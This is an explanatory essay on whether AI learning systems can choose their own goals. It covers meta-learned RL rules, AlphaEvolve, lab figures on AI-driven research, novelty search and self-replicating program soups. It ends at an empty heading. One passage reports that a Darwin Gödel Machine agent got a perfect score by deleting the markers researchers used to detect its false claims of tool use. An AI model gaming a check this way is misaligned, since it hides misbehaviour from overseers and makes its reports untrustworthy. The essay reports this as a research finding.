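The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on a standard set of 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier human-designed rule. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. On the usual Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a human tester, so 13.86 is about fourteen times the human's margin over random play.

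The outer loop had used the same 57 games to find the rule, so this figure alone cannot show that the rule works well in general. Oh and colleagues therefore kept Disco57 fixed and used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments and discovered a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which they had not used to discover either rule. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on a number of these benchmarks, and discovery worked better with more varied environments. Some of the predictions without a fixed meaning turned out to contain information about upcoming large rewards and about how spread out the policy's action probabilities would soon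 be.

The transfer is good evidence that a program can discover a generally useful learning rule, but not that the program chose a goal. The outer objective was the reward from the games, and reversing its sign in step 4 would have favoured rules that train agents to lose, as with the Go programs.

### Language models that rewrite algorithms

People can read and edit a learning rule more easily when it is written as code than when it is stored in a network. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searches for such code. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the better versions go into a pool that the model draws on for its next changes. Eureka searched for reward functions in a similar way, but AlphaEvolve can rewrite any program that a computer can score.

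*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes the use of AlphaEvolve on games with hidden information, such as poker. Many programs for these games learn from regret, which is how much better another action would have done. Suppose a program would have won 3 more chips by always raising, 1 more by always calling and fewer by always folding. In the simplest method, it then raises three quarters of the time, calls one quarter of the time and never folds. Later methods give less weight to old regrets, which come from a time when everyone played badly. AlphaEvolve found a variant, VAD-CFR, that adjusts this weight according to how much the regrets fluctuate, and it outperformed the best existing methods.

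The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented in the same year, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Its versions improved from solving 20 per cent of the tasks on a programming benchmark to solving 50 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims. The agent could rewrite itself, but people had chosen the benchmark and the detector. They could recognize the cheating only because they had a purpose that the score did not capture.

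It is still unclear which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a "severe lack of comparison" between the methods.

### The regress argument

In 1960 Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to form are derived from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also wrote. A similar argument can be made about two-level learning, where a program keeps an objective it has found because that objective does well by some other measure. DiscoRL kept a meta-network's targets because they led to more reward, and the reward came from scores that game designers had written for human players. Singh and colleagues' search kept the thirst penalty because it raised F, which they wrote. AlphaEvolve kept VAD-CFR because of how a scoring program rated it. Someone could automate the writing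 of scoring programs too, but something would then have to choose between them, and that choice would need its own objective. A computer cannot run infinitely many nested loops, so one must be the outermost, and in each of these systems people chose that loop's objective.

This is a good argument for claim 1, because it shows that each of these searches depends on some criterion that the search did not select. It does not establish claim 2. People have always supplied the outermost criterion, but that is weak evidence that they must, since all these researchers wanted a useful result and had no reason to leave the criterion out.

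A system choosing its own outermost objective would need a way to judge the candidates. If it uses its old objective, it will pick whichever candidate best serves that objective, so the old objective will still determine what it pursues. If it judges each candidate by that candidate's own standard, it will pick one that gives everything the highest score, much as Samuel's checkers program could have made its scores agree by counting the squares on the board. A system might instead hold several objectives and revise each in light of the others, as people seem to do with their values. The result would then depend on the initial objectives and the rule for revising them. A person would probably have written both, but the system might end up with objectives that nobody had written.

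The strongest reply to the regress argument is that the chain can end in survival. Singh and colleagues' own account of animals ends this way, because nobody wrote a fitness function for natural selection. If this account is right, claim 2 is false of learners in general, and its defenders need to explain why machines would be different.

Defenders of claim 2 can point out that a programmer decides what survival requires in a computer. If she deletes every program that gets a sum wrong, she has in effect written a score. But she could instead provide only memory and processing time, and let programs persist if they copy themselves before others overwrite them. The size of the memory and the instructions available would then influence which programs last, but she would not have ranked any of them. If this influence also counts as a criterion, claim 2 becomes almost empty, because it covers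 anything a person did that affected the outcome. The reply from survival therefore succeeds in principle, but experiments with self-copying programs are needed to show whether it works in practice. It is of little use to an engineer, who usually wants a particular result.

### Who directs AI research

In AI companies, the outermost loop is largely people deciding what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make the final decisions about expanding, pausing or releasing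 a system.

OpenAI's own usage figures fit this description. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produced. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without human involvement). "Leads" is level 4, at which the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had not reached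 level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

The word "leads" can therefore mislead, because a model at level 4 decides much of how to do a task, but a person has told it what to do. Even if the figure were 100 per cent, people could still be choosing every goal. The rating is also uncertain. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude classified the 15,000 tasks behind the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

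On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express summarises the findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

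Other people cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

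## Searching for novelty in place of a target

The outer loops in the previous section kept whatever raised a score that people cared about, such as points in a game or tasks solved on a benchmark. On some problems, though, rewarding progress towards a target leads a search into a dead end, and a search that ignores the target and rewards only unfamiliar behaviour does better.

### Deceptive scores

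Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls two fingers apart. To get free, the wearer has to push the fingers together first, which seems to trap them more firmly. A score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise the one move that helps. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the target in a reasonable time.

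Suppose a robot has to find the exit of a maze. One corridor leads straight towards the exit but stops at a wall just short of it, while the real route starts off in another direction. If fitness is closeness to the exit, robots stuck at the wall score better than robots that have begun the real route, so an evolutionary algorithm discards the robots that are on the right route. The score steers the search in the wrong direction, whereas in the flat landscapes that Minsky described it gives no direction.

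### The novelty search algorithm

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, replaced the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program runs each candidate and records a description of its behaviour. For a maze robot, this is the point where it stands when its time runs out.
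2. It compares the description with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
3. It calculates the candidate's novelty, the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the candidate enters the archive.
5. The most novel candidates reproduce with small random changes, and the program returns to step 1.

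Lehman and Stanley used k = 15, but k = 2 is enough for an example. Suppose earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 1), and two new robots, A and B, have just finished.

| Robot | End point | Distance to the exit | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 0) | **1.0** | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 6) | 11.7 | 6 and 10 | **8** |

A search for closeness to the exit keeps A, which is stuck at the wall. Novelty search keeps B, although B ended further from the exit than it started. If the next robot ends at (0, 7), its nearest neighbours are B, at a distance of 1, and the robot at the start, at a distance of 7, so its novelty is only 4. As robots fill one part of the maze, ending there adds less novelty, and the search moves to other parts. The archive keeps the search from returning to places it has already explored.

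### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. They used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections. The conditions differed only in the score used to select which robots reproduced: novelty, closeness to the exit, or a random number. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. The 2011 article repeats these results and adds a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

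| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | **39 of 40** | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before finding a solution, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal tested about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his tests, novelty alone found a solution fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact solutions.

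They also evolved a simulated two-legged robot, running each method 50 times. Robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. A robot that falls forwards travels further than one that stands and swings its legs, so selecting for distance can reward falling more than the beginnings of a walk.

The hard maze experiment makes objectives look worse than it has to because its fitness function uses straight-line distance, a poor measure of progress in a maze. Distance along the corridors would have raised the score with every step on the real route, but a designer who can measure that already knows the route. The experiment therefore shows that a sensible-looking score can be no better than chance, but it doesn't show that every score would be. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against reading it as proof that novelty search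 is better in general.

### What the experimenter still decides

Novelty search needs someone to choose which differences count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same. If they had instead recorded each robot's colour or the number of times it turned left, the search would have favoured new colours or new numbers of left turns.

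The result depended less on this choice than one might expect. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run instead of once, which made the space of possible behaviours enormous, and the search did about as well as before. They also made the description much coarser by dividing the hard maze into squares and treating all robots in the same square as identical. Even with the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, the search needed about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times as many as with the original description.

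Novelty search did much worse when each robot was described only by its distance from the exit, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. All points on a circle around the exit then count as the same place, so once some robots have reached the dead end, a robot at the same distance on the real route gets no credit for novelty. The coarse squares had at least distinguished between distant places. A description can therefore leave out a lot, as long as it does not merge the useful intermediate steps with the useless ones.

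Removing two of the maze's walls had a larger effect, cutting the success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. A robot could then wander into the empty space outside and always end somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. In the closed maze, the walls had partly served the purpose of a target, because a robot had to get round them to end somewhere new.

People also supplied information about the exit, though not through the score. Four of the robot's sensors indicated the exit's direction. The program checked whether each robot had finished within five units of the exit, because novelty search has no other test for when to stop.

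### Quality-diversity and minimal conditions

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found. Quality-diversity search does, because it looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells. The program repeatedly picks a stored candidate, makes an altered copy, tests it, and finds the cell it belongs in. The program keeps the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores better than the candidate already there.

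For a six-legged robot, the features might be how much of the time each leg touches the ground, and the score might be speed. A gait that barely uses the left front leg may be slow, but the algorithm keeps it because it competes only with similar gaits, and it can be useful later. Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in 2015 that a robot with a damaged leg could find a working gait in less than two minutes by trying stored gaits from different cells. An altered copy of a slow gait may also land in another cell and beat the gait stored there. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) credits this "goal switching" with helping such algorithms find solutions that are both good and varied.

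MAP-Elites keeps an ordinary fitness function but limits which candidates it compares. Another approach drops the fitness ranking and requires only that each candidate meet a minimal condition. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all must reproduce. They suggested that a minimal condition could make novelty search practical when the space of behaviours has no natural limits. In the maze with missing walls, for example, a designer could let robots reproduce only if they stay inside. The condition must be easy enough for some early candidates to meet. If robots had to reach the exit before reproducing, the first generation would probably leave no offspring.

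In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley evolved mazes and robots together, using minimal conditions for reproduction and no measure of novelty. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Among those that met these conditions, the program did not favor faster robots or harder mazes. The mazes still became more complicated, and robots evolved that could solve them. Brant and Stanley set the conditions, but they did not specify which mazes or what kind of robot should result.

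### Whether ambitious targets block their own discovery

Stanley and Lehman draw a much broader conclusion from this work in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*: searching for fixed objectives may ultimately limit what machine learning can achieve. To pursue a target, a search has to prefer candidates that seem closer to it. But the steps needed to reach an ambitious target often look nothing like the end result, a point Woolley (2012) also makes in a dissertation that Stanley supervised. A search that selects for resemblance will then discard those steps, and the more ambitious the target, the less likely anyone is to know which steps to reward instead.

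Their favourite evidence is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. Small neural networks drew the pictures. A visitor chose the ones they liked, the site produced randomly altered copies, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could also continue from pictures that other people had published. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Someone who wanted a car from the start would have had no reason to keep the face.

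Earle and colleagues also report other researchers' attempts to reproduce Picbreeder's pictures by using them as targets. Evolution towards a single target picture failed, and adding quality-diversity search helped. But gradient descent worked well on a network whose structure the researchers had fixed in advance. That weakens the broad conclusion, since one method can easily produce a target picture that another cannot.

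The game-playing programs are a stronger counterexample. Lehman and Stanley noted that a beginner at checkers always loses to a world-class opponent, so a score for winning gives it nothing to learn from. They proposed searching for new ways to lose until the search found a way to win. AlphaZero was still trained to win, but it avoided this problem through self-play, because its opponent was always about as good as it was. Whether pursuing a target prevents a program from reaching it therefore seems to depend on whether something else, here a well-matched opponent, provides intermediate steps at which better attempts already score higher than worse ones. Arguing from successes such as the car is also biased, because nobody traces the ancestry of pictures that led nowhere.

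Another objection is that novelty search still has an objective, because it scores candidates with a formula and keeps the highest scorers. That makes novelty an objective function by the definition used so far, and Lehman and Stanley wrote that the algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty". The objection is correct and supports claim 1, that learning needs some criterion. Novelty is an odd objective, though, because the same behaviour scores less each time it recurs, so no behaviour stays best. Novelty search is also consistent with claim 2, since people wrote the formula and chose how to describe behaviour.

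### Language models as judges of interest

A search for novelty can keep producing new behaviour that is dull. Lehman and Stanley admit that their search could continue long after a robot reached the exit, producing robots that each end at a slightly different point. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that any fixed formula for novelty is prone to this problem. They propose using a language model to identify what is interesting, because it has been trained on the large amount that people write about what interests or bores them.

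The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the survival game Crafter. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a pickaxe, and added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. One that favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing learned only 9, because it spent much of its time on the repetitive tasks. When GPT-3 also judged which tasks were interesting, and the program made the others a thousand times less likely to be chosen, the agent learned 14. The method worked well, but the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could recognise their distinction between new tasks and repeats.

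In 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with a language model that can process pictures, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model no target picture. In each session, it started from scratch or from a published picture, selected parents over 20 generations, and published one result. The team ran 2,000 sessions and repeated the experiment six times.

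The model tended to publish dozens of slight variations on the same form, and it kept returning to the same choices. On a measure of visual variety, its archive scored 0.614, against 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for choices made at random, though its pictures resembled common objects more than the random ones did. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random ones increased variety. Giving the model a thousand different personalities also increased variety, and the resulting archive slightly surpassed the human one on variety of meaning (0.734 against 0.730). But noisy, uninterpretable patterns then made up 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures, which probably inflated the score. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the team designed the measures to capture what it admired in the human archive. Newer models may do better, though Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor.

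It is unclear whose standard of interest such a model applies. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 people's ratings of how interesting mathematics problems were with those of 12 language models. The models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings, but most models did not reproduce how much people disagreed about each problem. The reasoning models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty, while people treated the two as only moderately related. The study used only 18 problems, but it suggests that a search guided by one model would follow a roughly average human taste, distorted by the model, and lose the differences in taste that led Picbreeder's visitors in many directions.

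Mathematicians seem to agree more. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) examined which theorems in a large library of computer-checked mathematics people had marked as main results, named, or put on lists. A single set of weights on features such as proof length captured at least 91 per cent of what could be predicted about each kind of choice. A language model that read the proofs did about as well as these features, and better only on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes that advantage to the model's knowledge of results that people already teach and celebrate. Such knowledge is likely to help least when a search finds something unprecedented.

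Human interest may also be the wrong standard for a machine's learning. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects that OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not help an artificial learner with different knowledge and design. A developer who wants useful discoveries may still prefer the human standard. In OMNI, the developer chooses the model and writes the prompt, but the standard comes from many people who never intended to set one.

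### Outcomes that the criterion does not describe

According to claim 3, the criterion must state the goal that the system ends up pursuing. In the hard maze, the criterion was distance from the places where other robots had ended, with no reference to the exit. Yet in 39 of 40 runs, the search produced a robot that reached the exit. A defender of claim 3 can point to the check that stopped the search, which did refer to the exit. Novelty search produced thousands of robots that ended elsewhere, and only this check identified the successful one.

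That defence fails for Picbreeder. People judged every picture, so claim 2 holds there, but they could recognise a car when one appeared without having described it beforehand. The criterion therefore need not describe the outcome a search reaches, even when people apply it at every step.

Reaching an outcome doesn't amount to pursuing it. A picture of a car doesn't pursue anything. To show that the exit is a robot's goal, someone would have to move the exit and see whether the robot still heads for it, as with the shelf in the mug example.

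## Programs that begin to copy themselves without a fitness function

Novelty search has no target, but it still ranks candidates with a formula. Selection can also happen without ranking. If something makes copies of itself in a limited space, and the copies can do the same, it becomes common without anyone preferring it.

Suppose a computer's memory holds 1,000 programs, half of type A and half of type B. In each round, the number of A programs doubles and the number of B programs grows by 80 per cent, and then the computer deletes programs at random until 1,000 are left. Each program is equally likely to be deleted, but the ratio of A to B still rises by a ninth each round. After 50 rounds, about 99.5 per cent of the programs are A, even though nobody scored the programs and the computer never compared them.

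A self-replicator is a program that, when run, writes a working copy of itself elsewhere in memory. Spreading alone does not make something a self-replicator. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye, which spreads through water although nobody would call it a self-replicating organism. For selection to improve anything, the copies must also sometimes differ from the original and pass on those differences.

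### Ancestors written by hand

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments with artificial organisms in 1953, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. The organisms were numbers in a row of 512 cells. In each generation, a number copied itself as many cells away as its own value, so a 5 appeared five cells to the right and a −3 three cells to the left. If two numbers landed in the same cell, another rule might add them together or remove both. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced as a unit, including parasites that could reproduce only beside a host. Barricelli later had groups play a game when they competed for the same place, and let the winner reproduce. Their play improved over the generations, but the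 game was a test that Barricelli had added.

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray developed in the early 1990s, used programs instead of numbers. The programs took turns on the processor and shared a limited memory, and the system removed some of them to make room for new ones. Ray wrote the first self-replicator himself. It had 80 instructions, 48 of which did nothing when executed. Ray (1995) explains that these served in groups of four as labels that the program used to find its own beginning and end and the places it had to jump to. Random copying errors produced variants. In runs where conditions favoured small programs, self-replicators of 22 instructions appeared overnight. Parasites appeared here too, as short programs that relied on their neighbours to reproduce.

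Avida, a similar system from 1993, places each program in a cell of a grid. A new program goes into a cell next to its parent and replaces any program already there. Selection in Avida is implicit, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), because faster replicators have a better chance of leaving offspring. But researchers usually add rewards for tasks. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which a program can read binary numbers and perform up to nine logical operations on them. The simplest operations double the program's share of processing time, and the hardest multiplies it by 32. These factors multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets a share about 34 million times as large. A person chose these rewards, and they work much like a fitness function.

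Avida's designers also supplied a hand-written ancestor, because they assumed that chance would never produce a self-replicator. The usual ancestor has 15 instructions from a set of 26. A thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to test every program of that length. But Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested only a billion of them at random and found 58 self-replicators. C G and colleagues later tested all of the roughly 209 billion programs of 8 instructions and found 914 self-replicators, or one in 228 million. There were none with 7 instructions. These numbers depend on what the instructions do, and Avida's instruction set has changed since 1993, so the designers' assumption may have been reasonable at the time.

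### The soup experiments

People started the copying in both Tierra and Avida. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether copying could start by itself. They filled a "soup" with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in the language they mainly used, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. The other bytes do nothing when executed but can serve as data.

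In each epoch, the computer did the following:

1. It paired the programs at random.
2. It joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes and ran it from the beginning, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. It split the string in the middle and put both halves back in the soup.

Instructions and data were on the same string, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The computer never added, removed or tested programs. Apart from the changes programs made to themselves and each other, the only changes were random mutations at a low rate.

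A self-replicator in this language needs only a short loop that copies the byte at one position to another, moves both positions along, and jumps back to the start. One that arose in the soup read its own code from left to right but wrote the copy from right to left, which worked because the code was a palindrome. If such a program comes first in a pair, both halves are self-replicators afterwards, but if it comes second, the other program runs first and may destroy it.

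The team detected a takeover by compressing the contents of the soup. Random bytes hardly compress, while a soup full of copies becomes much smaller. They ran each of these conditions 1,000 times:

| Start | Length | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 16,000 epochs | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | **about 50%** |
| Random programs | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
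| Random programs and one hand-written self-replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

The short runs suggest that the first random programs seldom included a self-replicator that could spread. Self-replicators also arose in runs without mutation, so random changes were not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

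In one run, researchers traced every byte back to its origin. A self-replicator appeared at around epoch 2,355, but it could not tolerate zeros in its code. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of self-replicators took over, although nobody had set a test for tolerating zeros.

Takeovers also happened in other languages. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself to the partner program, and nearly every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Self-replicators also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest self-replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that needed only 25 bytes, but its soup also remained almost completely random after billions of executions.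 When they put a hand-written self-replicator into either soup, it often took over quickly. SUBLEQ therefore allows selection among self-replicators, but they are apparently too rare for the first one to appear by chance.

### The 2026 correction

Two years later, two members of the original team helped correct its main explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that could recognise a single self-replicator before it spread. The detector runs a program beside random bytes, then runs whatever the program wrote there beside new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. It repeats this test several times and classes the program as a self-replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes reliably come out the same.

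This made it possible to compare paired interaction with plain guessing. The table shows how many programs each method tested on average before it found a self-replicator:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Paired interaction | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, with the mix of bytes that interaction writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
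| Random programs, each byte equally likely to be an instruction or not | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | **94,000** |

Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than paired interaction, but their program counts give a factor of about 53. The figure of 25 fits only if one counts the 2.5 million interactions instead of the 5 million programs those interactions produced.

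Interaction found self-replicators about six times faster than uniform guessing. But guessing was faster still when Knierim and colleagues drew the guesses from the mix of bytes that interaction produces, so interaction probably helped mainly by making useful bytes more common. They found no sign that interaction was an unusually powerful way to search.

The winning mix of bytes is a heuristic in the same sense as Samuel's checkers features. The researchers knew which bytes were instructions, so they made those common. They added the value 64 because the programs are 64 bytes long, and a program that starts with its reading and writing positions that far apart can copy itself without first lining them up. Adami and Labar had biased their search in Avida in a similar way. They took the mix of instructions from the 58 self-replicators they had already found, drew another billion programs from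 that mix, and found 14,495 self-replicators among them.

Random changes do badly when the mix of bytes doesn't favor useful ones. Drawing a whole new program replaces far more bytes than one interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of 1 in 50, which is closer to the rate at which interaction changes them. This method took 520,000 programs with the best mix of bytes and 200 million with a uniform mix. Interaction was 40 times faster than the uniform version, although nobody had specified which bytes were useful.

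The correction applies only to how the first self-replicator appears. A self-replicator can spread only when programs interact, because programs that mutate separately cannot overwrite each other. When the team cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces in too complex a way, self-replicators still appeared but no longer took over. The selection that follows a successful first copy still involves no score.

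### Copying and solving problems together

Programs that only copy themselves are of little use. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether programs could learn to copy themselves and calculate at the same time. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial, such as n + 1, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to calculate squares and cubes by repeated addition.

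Before a program could interact, the computer tested it on three random inputs between 0 and 15. If all three answers were right, its probability of interacting rose from 0.3 to 1.0, minus a penalty for the time it took. A correct program that used 50 of the 512 permitted steps interacted with a probability of about 0.97, and one that used all 512 with a probability of 0.7. The partner was usually a neighbour, but in 5 per cent of cases it could come from any grid.

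Passing the test only gave a program more opportunities to copy itself. Programs that could copy themselves eventually overwrote those that could calculate but not copy. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, the computer makes the copies. The setup also differs from Avida, where solving a task speeds up a program that already has a copying instruction and descends from a hand-written ancestor.

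Over a million epochs, self-replication and calculation both emerged from random bytes, usually in the same programs. The first successful self-replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, with a separate pair of instructions for each step. These instructions filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no space for calculation, so the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Later self-replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying. The number of solved tasks then grew.

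Programs also switched to LDIR when the team removed the tests, because programs with LDIR tolerate mutation better. The switch took longer, even though removing the tests let every program interact whenever its turn came, which should have sped up evolution in general. In another set of runs, the team disabled LDIR and most related instructions, and programs evolved a longer loop that copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, this loop had still not fully replaced the early method after ten million epochs.

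In a minority of runs, the penalty for slow answers had an unintended effect. Programs evolved to check register D, a part of the processor that held the input during a test and was always zero when a program met a partner. If the register was zero, they copied themselves. Otherwise, they stopped as soon as they had the answer, and some also skipped the copying code, which would have taken time and achieved nothing during the test.

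Separate populations, each working on a single task, solved very few tasks. Even when the team gave all 524,288 programs the same task, repeating this for each of the 32 tasks, the populations together solved at most 15 of the simplest ones. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers did not help. The connected grids solved many more tasks because programs could move from a grid with an easy polynomial to one with a harder polynomial and adapt there.

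Cicala and colleagues compare the failure of the single-task runs to the deceptive targets that led Lehman and Stanley to novelty search. The comparison is fair up to a point, but each of the connected grids also had a target. The experiment therefore supports using many related targets over one, but doesn't test running without any. A planned sequence of tasks also worked better when the team based it on the routes that programs had taken between the grids, so people could use what had emerged in the soup to choose better targets.

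Self-copying turned out to be a handicap for solving the tasks. In a comparison version, the computer overwrote the partner with an exact copy of the selected program. The table gives the share of 2,000 runs in which each kind of task was solved:

| Task | Programs had to copy themselves | Computer made the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (18 tasks) | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic (10 tasks) | about 50–60% | **over 96%** |
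| Cubic (4 tasks) | 3.8–7.0% | **21.0–30.8%** |

When the computer makes the copies, a program can use all 32 bytes for calculation and never loses a solution to a copying error. The programs that copied themselves reached each solution by a greater variety of routes. This variety might matter on other problems, but it did not lead to more solutions here. Letting the computer do the copying is the better choice for an engineer who only wants polynomials.

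### The experimenter's share

In all these experiments, people chose the instructions, the length of the programs, the size of the memory, how programs met, and how long each pair could run. SUBLEQ shows how much the instructions matter. Cotler and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing a simple artificial world that can carry out any computation but in which no pattern can keep copying itself in more than a trivial way. Its moving parts halt if they meet or enter each other's territory, so they can't pass on the information that a copy would need. A designer therefore can't assume that self-replicators will appear in every medium that can carry out any computation.

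When the 2024 team tried their first version of Forth on one long string instead of separate programs, no self-replicators arose, so they switched to a different set of instructions. In effect, the researchers selected languages by whether copying began, which limits any claim that self-replication arises by itself almost anywhere.

The instructions determine which programs can copy themselves, much as chemistry determines which molecules can, but the 2024 team never wrote a rule that ranked one program above another. Their experiment is therefore a case against claim 2, that a human must write the criterion, unless choosing the medium counts as writing one.

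In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, claim 2 is true of the calculating but not of the copying. People wrote the polynomials and decided how much a right answer was worth, but nobody wrote a test for copying, which every lineage that lasted could do. Because the test covers only polynomials, the copying would also count against claim 3, that the criterion must state the goal the system ends up pursuing, but only if copying were a goal of the programs.

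There is little reason to think that a self-replicator in these soups is goal-directed, since goal-directed behaviour has to be flexible. A self-replicator can copy itself over many different partners, but it runs the same few instructions each time. If someone disabled LDIR, a program that depended on it would stop copying and would not switch to another method. In the runs without LDIR, another method evolved over many generations, starting from new random programs. The programs that check register D come closest to flexible behaviour, since they do different things in different circumstances, but this is still one fixed response to one number. What such a program will do is easier to predict by reading its instructions than by assuming that it wants to reproduce.

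### How small these experiments are

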